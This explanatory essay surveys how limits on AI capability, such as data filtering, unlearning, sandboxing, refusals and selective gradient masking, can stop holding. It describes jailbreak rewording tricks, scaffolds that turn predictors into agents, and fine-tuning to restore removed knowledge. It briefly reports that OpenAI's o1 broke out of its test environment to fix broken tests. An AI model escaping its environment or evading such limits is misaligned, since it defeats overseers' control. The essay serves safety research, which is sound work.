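# How AI systems come to exceed the capability limits set at their release

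## What a capability limit is and how it can stop holding

A capability limit is a deliberate restriction on what a released AI system is able to do, as opposed to what it is willing to do. A developer might keep texts on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, or sell a programming assistant that cannot reach the internet. The system can later exceed such a limit if a customer connects it to better software, someone trains it further, or the developer lifts the restriction to avoid losing sales. Researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable, and about how useful a limit is if it is. Their disagreement depends largely on how developers build language models and what software people use with them.

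### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple units, arranged in layers, pass numbers to one another to turn input text into output text. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and they determine how the model responds. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on one example after another and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it less wrong.

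The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes model development as a series of stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on a vast collection of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on far less data, and developers use it to make a model follow instructions or do well in a particular field. It costs so much less than pre-training that people who could never afford to build a model can often afford to alter one. The report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model.

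A model's weights normally stay fixed after training ends. A conversation does not change them, so the next one starts from the same weights.

On its own, a model only turns text into text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are outside programs it can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a web browser. The model requests a tool by writing a line of text in an agreed format. The software around the model recognises the line, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text the model processes next. This software, called a scaffold or, in many papers of 2026, a harness, also supplies instructions and memory and determines what happens next. A scaffold that repeats this cycle until a task is finished turns a model into what the field calls an agent.

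People distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The distinction matters for capability limits because the same model can be part of a weak system or a strong one. Even without tools, a model's ability depends on the conditions in which it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". Computing time is one of those conditions, since models trained to reason step by step solve harder problems when users let them run for longer. Measuring a limit under one set of conditions therefore does not establish it under others.

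Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, so the provider keeps control of the weights. Customers send requests over the internet, and the provider can monitor the traffic, change the model or withdraw it. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a service without handing over the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It cannot be recalled after release, because although websites can take the files down, which stops casual users, anyone who has saved a copy still has it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore directs developers' attention, before training begins, to the design and training choices they cannot revise after release. Theft of a hosted model's weights would cause much the same loss of control, although Bengio and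 colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

### Four things that go by the name of limits

The word "limit" covers several arrangements that fail in different ways.

A model may lack a capability because it never learned it. Developers can bring this about through data filtering, which means leaving material on a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several fairly small models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. The models did badly on questions about that subject and showed no observable loss on other subjects.

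A developer may also try unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had acquired. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a demanding test, under which a capability is gone only if restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it did.

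Withholding tools or access, by contrast, limits the system without changing the model's weights. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes this as controlling a system's options. It gives the examples of a factory robot that cannot reach the outside world and a computer without an internet connection, which rules out certain kinds of hacking however skilled the program running on it. Engineers call it sandboxing when they block an agent from posting to the internet or editing files. Leaving out memory, so that every session starts blank, is another limit of this kind. These limits hold for as long as whoever runs the scaffold chooses to keep them.

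Refusal safeguards are training or filtering that makes a system decline requests it could fulfil. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes refusals trained into the model's weights from those produced by a separate classifier, which sits in front of the model, detects forbidden subjects and returns a stock answer.

A refusal safeguard is not strictly a capability limit, because the model still has the ability behind it. Rewording a question is often enough to get a forbidden answer, which shows that the model could already give it. People have done this by putting the question in Morse code or Swahili, or by splitting it into several innocent-looking parts. Many current models resist these tricks, but Bengio and colleagues describe a recent project that still collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public.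 According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models get larger.

People often mistake refusal for a capability limit because the two look alike to users. A model that cannot explain how to culture a virus and a model trained not to explain it both return nothing useful, so anyone who tests only the finished product may be unable to tell them apart. This is a good reason to test a model both before and after its developer adds refusals.

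### Why developers accept the cost

One reason to limit a system's capability, Carlsmith argues, is that a less capable system's behaviour is easier to anticipate and correct. Such a system would also have more trouble gaining or keeping power, and so would have a stronger incentive to cooperate with people and make do with what they provide. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not assume the system was given good objectives, since a limit could contain the damage if they turn out to be wrong.

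Preventing misuse is a more immediate reason to limit a model's capabilities. If a model doesn't know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a malicious user cannot get that knowledge out of it by clever wording. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes giving the public a version of a model that lacks some risky capability, and giving vetted researchers a version that has it.

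Limits also make AI systems less useful, though. A model without advanced knowledge of virology is of little use to a virologist developing a vaccine, and an agent without internet access cannot book a flight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limits on autonomy, generality or intelligence among current approaches to safety, with the caveat that the methods are not always reliable or competitive. Competitiveness matters as much as reliability here, because a limit that makes a product worse gives somebody a reason to remove it.

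### Five routes past a limit

A limit can stop holding in any of the following ways.

1. Someone gives the system tools or a better scaffold. The weights do not change, but the system now reaches information or takes actions that it could not before.
2. Someone fine-tunes the model, and the new training supplies what the developer left out or brings back what the developer tried to remove.
3. The system begins to accumulate experience. It may do so through external memory, meaning records kept outside the weights that it writes in one session and reads in a later one, or through continual learning, which goes on after release and changes the weights themselves.
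4. The system helps to make a successor, a later model that does not have the limit. It might write training data or code for that model, or carry out some of the research behind it.
5. The developer relaxes the limit.

An invented example shows how these differ. A company releases a hosted coding assistant for writing business software. It has filtered texts on computer security out of the training data, it gives the assistant no network access, and every session starts blank. One customer calls the model from its own scaffold, which includes a search engine, so the assistant can now draw on published accounts of software flaws that its training never covered. Another customer uses the company's fine-tuning service to train the assistant on several thousand worked examples of such flaws, after which it no longer needs to look them up. A third lets it keep notes between sessions, and within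 six months the notes describe what breaks in that customer's own systems, which no training text could have supplied. Meanwhile, the company's engineers have the assistant write practice problems and data-processing code for their next model, which will be larger. The company hasn't yet decided whether to filter that model's training data. Finally, a rival starts selling an assistant that browses the web and repairs security holes, customers ask why this one doesn't, and the company turns on network access in an update.

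The example is invented, but its first step resembles a real result. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the dangerous biology knowledge, could still use that information when it appeared in their input, as it would if a search tool had retrieved it.

Only fine-tuning changed the assistant's weights, though continual learning would too. The company's control also varies. It could have refused to offer fine-tuning and could have watched for customers who connected the assistant to security databases. If it had published the weights, whoever downloaded them would have chosen the tools, training and memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models that include what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. No technical measure inside the assistant would have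 stopped the company from using it to build a successor or from changing company policy.

### Three views of what follows

Some people think every limit is temporary, because the incentives to make AI systems more capable are strong and lasting, and that any safety plan that depends on keeping the systems weak will become obsolete. Others think limits can last if developers build them into a system's purpose and what it learns, for example by making specialised systems that are each good at one kind of work. A third group accepts that limits wear away but thinks they are useful because the delay gives people time to study the system in use, repair its weaknesses and prepare for stronger systems.

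Much of the disagreement between these views is about facts. Tools and scaffolds might let an unchanged model do new tasks, or they might mostly make it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. If the second is closer to the truth, careful testing before release could reveal most of what will come later, and a developer could allow for it. For fine-tuning, the open questions are how much data, money and skill it takes to undo a limit in the weights, and whether this is harder when the model never learned the material than when it was trained to forget it. Records of past work might give a system new abilities or only keep it from repeating mistakes, and Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to predict what a system that keeps learning will become able to do. It is also unclear how much a system with real gaps in its abilities can contribute to a successor without them.

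Even a limit that could survive every technical attack depends on its developer keeping it when competitors don't keep theirs, and on no competitor releasing a stronger system. Anyone who defends limits as a way to cause delay should estimate how long that delay would be, because a delay of several years would justify much greater sacrifices than one of a few months.

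## The case that every limit is temporary

The strongest argument that limits always wear off is that a system can gain abilities just by working the way customers would like, even without an attacker or a careless developer. It starts with a short passage in Carlsmith's report about keeping a system from gaining abilities after release. Suppose Bob learns how to hack into bank accounts. He is now more likely to consider plans that involve hacking, and to carry them out, because they have become real options for him. Carlsmith thinks something similar applies to AI systems, so anyone who relies on a system's weakness may have to control how much its inputs increase its capabilities. He expects this to be easier while the weights stay fixed. But people may also want systems that learn while they work and remember earlier events, and he thinks the abilities those systems develop could be hard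 to predict or control.

People who hold that every limit is temporary go further than this "could". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system can learn new tasks efficiently.
2. Deployment, meaning the system's use by real customers, supplies material to learn from, feedback on attempts, and time.
3. The system could learn the skill it lacks from that material, feedback and time.
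4. So the system will not lack the skill for long, and a limit that consisted in lacking it will end.

The argument covers only what a system gains from its inputs. Carlsmith treats the developer's efforts to enlarge or retrain a system as a further problem. So if the argument works, a limit would end even if nobody fine-tuned the system or lifted a restriction.

### Having a skill and being able to acquire it

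A model that fails every question about virology lacks a skill, but the argument that every limit is temporary depends on whether the model could learn that skill from a textbook and some practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher, based his definition of intelligence on this difference between having a skill and being able to acquire it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet wanted to stop researchers from mistaking skill for intelligence, since a developer with unlimited training data can train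 a system to almost any level of skill at a task known in advance.

Chollet's formal version separates a learner from the skill programs it generates. A skill program takes in a situation and returns a response, and the learner uses feedback to generate a better program. Each program is a frozen version of what the learner could do at one moment, and its skill is its average score over all the test runs it might face. A task is within the learner's scope if some sequence of situations, responses and feedback would lead the learner to a program good enough to count as solving the task. He calls such a sequence a sufficient curriculum.

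A test before release measures skill, or what a system can already do, whereas the argument that limits are temporary is about scope, or what the system could learn to do. A system can score zero on a subject well within its scope. Eric Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, that ordinary speech blurs the two, because people call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) favors the first sense and revives H. Woodrow's phrase "The capacity to acquire capacity".

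*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. This doubt doesn't weaken the argument about limits, which only requires that systems learn well, whether or not that counts as intelligence.

### From Bostrom to Sutskever

The argument is older than the language models people now apply it to. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling machines far more capable than people, uses the term "stunting" for limiting a system's abilities or the information that reaches it. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought it might be hard to stunt a system enough to avoid danger while keeping it useful. He also warned that a strong system might infer a great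 deal from little information, in which case leaving a subject out of its training would not keep it ignorant for long. John Danaher, who wrote about the same chapter for the IEET, reports that Bostrom wanted any limits in place before a system became superintelligent, since it might be impossible to impose them afterwards.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, explains that Bostrom expected a self-improving AI to prioritize electrical engineering over impressionist painting, because engineering helps with a wide variety of goals. If so, limits on the most broadly useful skills would be among the first to go. A system would not have to exceed all its limits for this to matter. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, reports that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe.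 But that estimate assumes a patient actor with no opponents, so it is weak evidence about a system that has both rivals and overseers.

Bostrom was describing a machine far more capable than any that existed when he wrote, and present models may not be able to infer as much as it could. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data evidently did not infer the missing biology from the rest of their training data, but a much stronger model might.

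Drawing on Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Carlsmith argues that developers might build a general learner even if a narrower system were safer, because some tasks have too little training data. Nobody can show a model a million examples of designing a good railway system or being an effective chief executive. A developer may instead have to train the model on something plentiful, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text, and rely on it to apply what it learned to the job. Carlsmith also cites Bostrom's point that the most efficient route to widespread automation may be agents that can learn almost any new task very efficiently. Carlsmith adds that such agents could still end up quite specialised later.

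In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an AI system whose release would include a period of learning by trial and error. He thinks the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) has led people to picture a mind that is complete from the start. By that standard, he said, a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He compared the system he has in mind to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows very little and then goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Patel suggested that he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*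 (2025).

Testing such a system on the day of its release would reveal little about what it could do a year later. But Sutskever's remarks support the premises of this argument more than its conclusion. He told Patel that nobody yet knew how to build the systems he was describing, and that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". He thinks much depends on understanding reliable generalisation, at which people seem much better than models. He was not sure how anyone could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he said it would help, which suggests he is not convinced that every limit is temporary.

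### Whether a released model still learns

Taken literally, Chollet's scheme counts against the premise that a released system can learn new tasks. In one of his examples, a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is the learner and the finished network is only a skill program. On that reading, a company that releases a model with fixed weights gives its customers a skill program and keeps the training algorithm.

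Language models fit this scheme less well. Even with fixed weights, O'Brien and colleagues' models could use biology that appeared in their input. Chollet also allows skill programs to have working memory and adapt to new situations within their task. If the task is to respond usefully to whatever text a customer supplies, it covers a great deal.

It is harder to say how far such an ability reaches. Chollet observes that human bodies evolved for running on the savanna but can climb Everest, and that human minds evolved for different problems but can learn linear algebra. Yet those minds have odd gaps. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and can hardly manage four. Chollet attributes this to innate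 assumptions, which make some skills quick to learn and determine which ones people can learn at all.

An AI system might have gaps like these, and a limit that coincided with one could last a long time. But developers would be unwise to count on this, because they would first have to find the gap, and it might not involve a dangerous capability. People also get around their own gaps by working together or using outside aids, although Chollet considers those gains incremental.

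It is also hard to measure how general a system's learning is. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. A model could score very well on it and still be slow to learn tax law from a few months in an accountant's office.

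Sceptics can also object that whatever a fixed model learns within a session is shallow and disappears when the session ends. This may not matter for misuse, because one session can be enough and the user can supply the same material again next time. For a system in steady use, notes in external memory can carry facts from one session to the next, but they preserve skill less well, just as reading a book about the violin is not enough to learn to play it. The objection is therefore strong for skills that take practice, though it would not apply to systems that update their own weights after release.

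### What ordinary use can teach

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "the system could learn this" to "the system will learn this in use". A system could learn a task if a sufficient curriculum exists somewhere, but the argument holds only if customers supply that curriculum in the course of ordinary business. *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares learners that are assumed to have unlimited data, computing power and time, which no workplace offers.

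Chollet has a formula for how much a learner must supply for itself. He calls the quantity generalisation difficulty:

$$GD_{T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt})}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

$T$ is the task, $C$ is the curriculum and $\theta$ is the level of skill that counts as success. $Sol$ is the shortest program that reaches that level in the test, and $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material. $H$ measures length. The denominator is the length of the successful program, and the numerator is how much someone who already had the practice program would still have to write to produce it. Suppose the successful program is 1,000 bits long. If the practice program leaves 100 bits to add, the difficulty is 0.1, and if it leaves 900, the difficulty is 0.9. No general method can compute these lengths exactly, so the formula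 is more useful for thinking about limits than for measuring them.

A coding assistant that never studied computer security might now maintain a company's payroll software. It processes bug reports, crashes and repairs, and it can test each attempted fix by running it. That is decent practice for finding security holes, so the difficulty is fairly low. The same work contains almost nothing about culturing viruses, so the difficulty for that skill would be close to 1. Chollet also notes that the simplest behaviour that succeeds during practice leaves out whatever the practice did not require, even if it would have helped elsewhere. Experience in payroll may therefore produce a system that is excellent at payroll and not much else, unless somebody sets out to teach it more.

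Some skills require equipment as well as information. Learning a laboratory technique takes cells, instruments and many failed attempts, and a system without access to a laboratory cannot replace these with careful reading. Defenders of the argument can reply that copies of an AI system can share experience in a way that people cannot. Patel suggested to Sutskever that if copies of one model learned different jobs across the economy and then combined what they had learned, the result would be functionally superintelligent even if the software never improved itself. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but he would not say how rapid, because the world is big and much of it moves at its own speed.

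Sharing experience helps most where events are rare but trials take little time or equipment. Ten thousand copies of a coding assistant will together encounter nearly every kind of software fault. But more copies don't make a cell culture grow faster, and they gain nothing from equipment that none of them can use. The conclusion that every limit is temporary is therefore much more plausible for programming than for laboratory biology.

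*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom's version of the argument depends on an agent rapidly getting better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and that a mathematical model of a reasoning agent reveals important limits on such improvement. This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine could improve by redesigning itself in isolation, but it applies less to a system that learns from customers, who supply new information every day.

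### Freezing the learner

A developer could also limit a system's ability to learn without limiting its other capabilities. Drexler argues that a system can be competent without being able to learn. A brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories would still be brilliant at solving problems. Separating competence from learning is standard practice in AI development, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. Learning can happen outside the released system, with the developer collecting data from many copies, using it to train an improved version, and testing that version before releasing it.

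This is the strongest objection to the argument, because it denies the first premise without assuming anything exotic. It still has a drawback for anyone who wants a permanent limit. No single version in Drexler's scheme gains skills, but the service as a whole does every time the developer releases an upgrade. A missing skill can return in version six if version five's customers generated the right data and nobody filtered it out. The developer can, however, test each fixed version before deciding whether to release it.

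Customers may not accept frozen systems. Sutskever expects strong pressure to deploy AI throughout the economy once it can learn jobs quickly, unless regulation stops this. Carlsmith mentions that some of the pressure comes from customers such as a factory owner who would rather not buy new robots every time the product changes.

The proposal also faces a technical difficulty, which affects some versions more than others. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge and the ability to learn is partly subjective, because knowledge makes further learning easier. A model that knows a lot of chemistry will pick up biochemistry quickly. A developer who wanted to remove the ability to learn biology might also have to remove much of the chemistry, and with it much of what chemists were paying for. Freezing the weights and withholding memory avoid this problem because they leave the model able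 to learn within a session and only stop it from keeping what it learns.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a system that works for a long time with memory and feedback should come to do tasks that the same model could not do at release, however many times it tried. Becoming more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do would be much weaker evidence, since the system arguably had those skills all along. Better learners should also need less material to get past their limits, so a newer model should need fewer documents or trials than an older one to recover a subject that its developer filtered out.

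Limits should fail sooner on tasks where feedback is faster. A system can check its own programming attempts in seconds, so limits on programming should fail well before limits on work that requires a laboratory. If demand for learning systems is as strong as Sutskever expects, frozen products should also lose customers to products that learn.

The view would be weaker if systems worked for years with relevant material and feedback and still lacked the abilities they lacked at first. It would also be weaker if frozen systems stayed competitive, because developers could then keep the learning to themselves without losing much.

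None of these tests can refute the general claim that every limit is temporary, since a limit that has lasted ten years may still fail in the eleventh. A prediction is useful to a developer only if it specifies a skill, a kind of use and a period. For example, someone might predict that after six months of supervised maintenance work, a coding assistant whose developer filtered all texts on security out of its training data will find as many exploitable flaws as an unfiltered one. A developer could run that experiment before deciding how much to rely on the filter.

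## The case that limits can be built to last

People who think limits can last usually concede that a restriction added to a finished general model will not hold. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. Defenders of lasting limits blame this on timing and think a limit can hold if developers build it into the system's design, its training or the way they serve it to customers.

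Four proposals follow from this. Developers could build narrow systems that each do one job, or systems that predict and explain but never act. They could keep dangerous knowledge out of publicly released weights. Or they could freeze the weights and never let them leave the company.

### Many narrow systems

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which AI systems together can do nearly any job, although no single system can do them all. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Customers want particular jobs done, such as designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no one service needs every skill. When somebody wants a service that doesn't exist yet, separate development tools build and test it under human guidance. The services as a whole are general because new ones can keep being made.

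Drexler gives two reasons why the products would stay narrow. First, information that never enters a system, in training or in use, cannot appear in its output. A system can infer only some of what is missing. Nobody could, for example, work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. A system also cannot pass on information it lacks to other systems. Second, optimising a system hard for one task removes abilities that use computing power without helping, so a vision system will not become good at proving theorems. Drexler adds that a system trained with access to an efficient outside tool for some skill will not develop that skill itself, and its developer can then see when it uses the tool.

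A narrow system in this sense may still know a great deal. Drexler's example is a translation service that uses deep knowledge of psychology, geophysics and chemistry to improve its work, but only translates. That may be reassuring about what the service will do on its own, but it is less so about misuse, because someone with the weights could fine-tune it to use its knowledge of chemistry for something else.

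A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to Carlsmith much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised tools also tend to work better. The torch, camera and speakers in a phone are all worse than the best separate ones, but people carry the phone because one device is cheaper to make and easier to store than several. Carlsmith thinks general AI systems will have the same advantage, and that customers will prefer one personal assistant to four that separately handle email, scheduling, travel and research.

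He also points out that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a general agent. Suppose a business owner asks a managing program to find new customers. The program gets a plan from one service, market research from another and persuasive messages from a third, then has a fourth send them. None of the services has exceeded its limit, but together they do what a general agent would do. Drexler's own model includes services that coordinate other services, and he concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects that someone will build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

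Drexler replies that people can inspect a set of separate parts more easily than one opaque system, because they can test each part alone and monitor the messages between them. If a program that organises food production starts calling services for making neurotoxins, that should trigger a warning. It also follows from his point about missing information that ten systems that lack knowledge of virology still lack it when they work together. Coordination therefore undermines limits on a system's generality or independence much more than limits on its knowledge, provided that no part can look that knowledge up.

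A bigger problem for the proposal is that developers now typically start from one general model and fine-tune it for particular jobs. A narrow product made this way still contains the general model, and its narrowness is the kind of late addition that defenders of lasting limits expect to fail. A developer could instead train a smaller specialist model on the general model's outputs. Drexler lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to bound what a system contains. But the developer would have to decide that the specialist is worth the extra work when the general model is already available.

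### Prediction without action

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose limiting an AI system's ability to act rather than the subjects it can address. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, in which a world model generates causal theories to explain the observed data and an inference system uses those theories to calculate the probability of possible answers to a question. If a chemist asked whether a compound would damage the liver, Scientist AI would return a probability and do nothing more. It models the world itself, whereas a language model learns how people write about the world. It has no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation, and its only "actions" are calculations of probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that removing one pillar of agency would be enough to prevent a system from being an agent, but their design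 constrains both goals and the means of acting as a precaution.

Holden Karnofsky described an earlier version of this idea in 2011, which he called tool AI. His example, quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide what to do. An agent would score the routes in the same way and then drive. Karnofsky found this distinction reassuring because a programmer who can separate the two steps can always choose to display the answer rather than act on it.

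The same separation makes the limit easy to undo, because anybody else can choose to carry the answer out. Let $a$ be an action and $G$ a goal. A predictor that can estimate the probability of reaching $G$ after each action has already done the hard part of choosing

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid a),$$

which means the action most likely to reach the goal. A scaffold only has to list some actions, ask for the probabilities, execute the best action and repeat. It would work badly if the list left out good actions or the predictor was poor at long sequences of events, but these are engineering problems of an ordinary kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself takes up the possibility that Scientist AI could become an agent through deliberate modification, or without anyone intending it.

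*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, argues that a tool might recommend this change itself. If its owner asks for the best plan that the owner's resources allow, those resources include the AI, which may be the best of them. The best plan may then be to use the AI as an agent. This is more of a worry for a system that writes plans than for one that assigns probabilities to answers written by someone else, though the difference shrinks if people keep asking which plan would work best.

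Branwen also thinks tools will lose to agents in the market. He relies on Amdahl's law, which implies that if people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most $1/h$ times as fast. A trading program whose human overseers take up half of the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the software becomes. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human partner once made the team better. By about 2007, Branwen reports, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

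Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, what to look up and how long to think. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by imitating human games and superhuman level by playing against itself. Branwen's proof is that an agent that only answers is a tool, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

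The proof establishes that the gap cannot favour tools, but not how large it is. Branwen accepts that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train. Amdahl's law also supports the case for tools wherever the slow step is outside the computer. If a clinical trial takes two years and a doctor spends a day reviewing the AI's recommendation, removing the doctor saves about 0.14 per cent of the time. A system that only predicts could compete for a long time in drug research while losing quickly in trading.

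*Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that developers can't get a tool simply by deciding to, because models behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that today's models aren't passive, but Bengio and colleagues don't assume they are. They want to build a different kind of system because training on tasks tends to produce agents, and the example doesn't show that a system trained only to estimate probabilities would also act like an agent.

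Scientist AI would still do little to prevent misuse. Accurate answers about pathogens are dangerous if the person asking intends harm, even when the system answering is not an agent. Branwen cites Bostrom's point that a question-answering machine that works as intended would give its operator immense power. A developer worried about this would have to limit what the system knows.

### Removable knowledge

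Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data is the obvious way to build a lasting limit, but it depends on finding them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could find 98% of the hazardous biology documents only if more than half of the documents it flagged were false positives. A looser filter would discard less of the useful text but miss more of the dangerous text. Some dangerous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents.

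*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the documents and controlling which weights learn from them. The gradient is the set of adjustments that training calculates for the weights after each example. Gradient routing multiplies some of those adjustments by zero, so that examples on a chosen subject change only a chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

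Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version, selective gradient masking. They divide the weights, also called parameters, into a small group $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ for the unwanted subject and a large group $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ for everything else. In one experiment, the small group had one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units, which are two kinds of component inside a language model. Training then treats text in three ways:

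- When a text clearly belongs to the unwanted subject, the whole network processes it, but only the small group learns. The gradient becomes $\{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\, 0\}$.
- When a text clearly belongs elsewhere, the algorithm sets the small group to zero while the network processes it, so the other weights learn to manage without that group.
- When nobody is sure, training proceeds as usual and both groups can learn.

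At the end, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$ for good.

This method's advantage over filtering is in how it handles uncertain texts. Once the small group has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology texts mostly adjust that group too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one model, they let predictions of the word "California" train only a single slot in its internal signal. The slot also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words to it. With filtering, by contrast, every document the filter misses can train the whole network.

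Shilov and colleagues checked this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, the filtered model improved at Spanish much faster than the masked model did. They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. At the same level of performance on other subjects, the masked model did worse on biology than the filtered models, even when the filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. These models are tiny by commercial standards. In tests on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew. This is encouraging, but far from proof that the same would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

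The method also produces two versions of the same model. Just before setting the small group to zero, the developer saves a copy. That copy can still answer questions about virology, and the developer can host it for vetted laboratories. Everybody else can use the version with the group set to zero. Someone who downloads that version cannot switch the virology knowledge back on, because the file doesn't contain it. With filtering, a developer would have to train two models to offer both versions.

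The arrangement is vulnerable to theft, since anyone who steals the full version gets all its capabilities. A vetted user could also have the full version write virology lessons and use them to fine-tune the public version. The developer can try to prevent this by checking vetted users' requests, but virologists have legitimate reasons to ask many questions about virology.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the technique to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. During what the paper calls relocation, hazardous text can change only a set of target experts, and general text can change only the original ones. For general text, the router's score for every target expert is set to minus infinity, so the router never chooses them. The original experts learn to work without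 the target experts, and the hazardous knowledge they already hold should decay because hazardous text no longer reinforces it. The parts that all text passes through, such as the attention layers, stay frozen. A developer could therefore start from an existing model, which would save a lot of money. But any trace of hazardous knowledge in the frozen parts would remain, so it is harder to be confident that deleting the target experts has removed everything.

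Like filtering, these methods don't stop a model from using dangerous information in its input. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing, helps with this. But none of the defences they tested withstood attackers who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Confinement also requires a subject with a reasonably clear boundary. Biology can be separated from most of Wikipedia, but finding a security hole takes much the same skill as repairing it, so a developer who removed one ability from a model would probably remove the other too.

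### Weights that stay with the provider

A provider that hosts its model can address some of these problems by screening the documents customers supply and refusing to sell fine-tuning on dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues call arbitrary modification by users the defining challenge for open-weight safety, and hosting prevents it. If the weights also stay fixed, as in Drexler's scheme, customers get the same model the provider tested.

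Such a limit lasts only as long as the company's control, which can end if the model is stolen or customers insist on a general agent. Carlsmith uses Bob, his potential bank hacker, to raise a different problem. Carlsmith can safely hire Bob as a contractor partly because he doesn't give Bob access to the company bank account. If Bob is better at hacking than Carlsmith realises, that precaution may fail without anyone noticing. A provider that relies on restricting what its model can access has to keep strengthening those restrictions as models get better at computer security.

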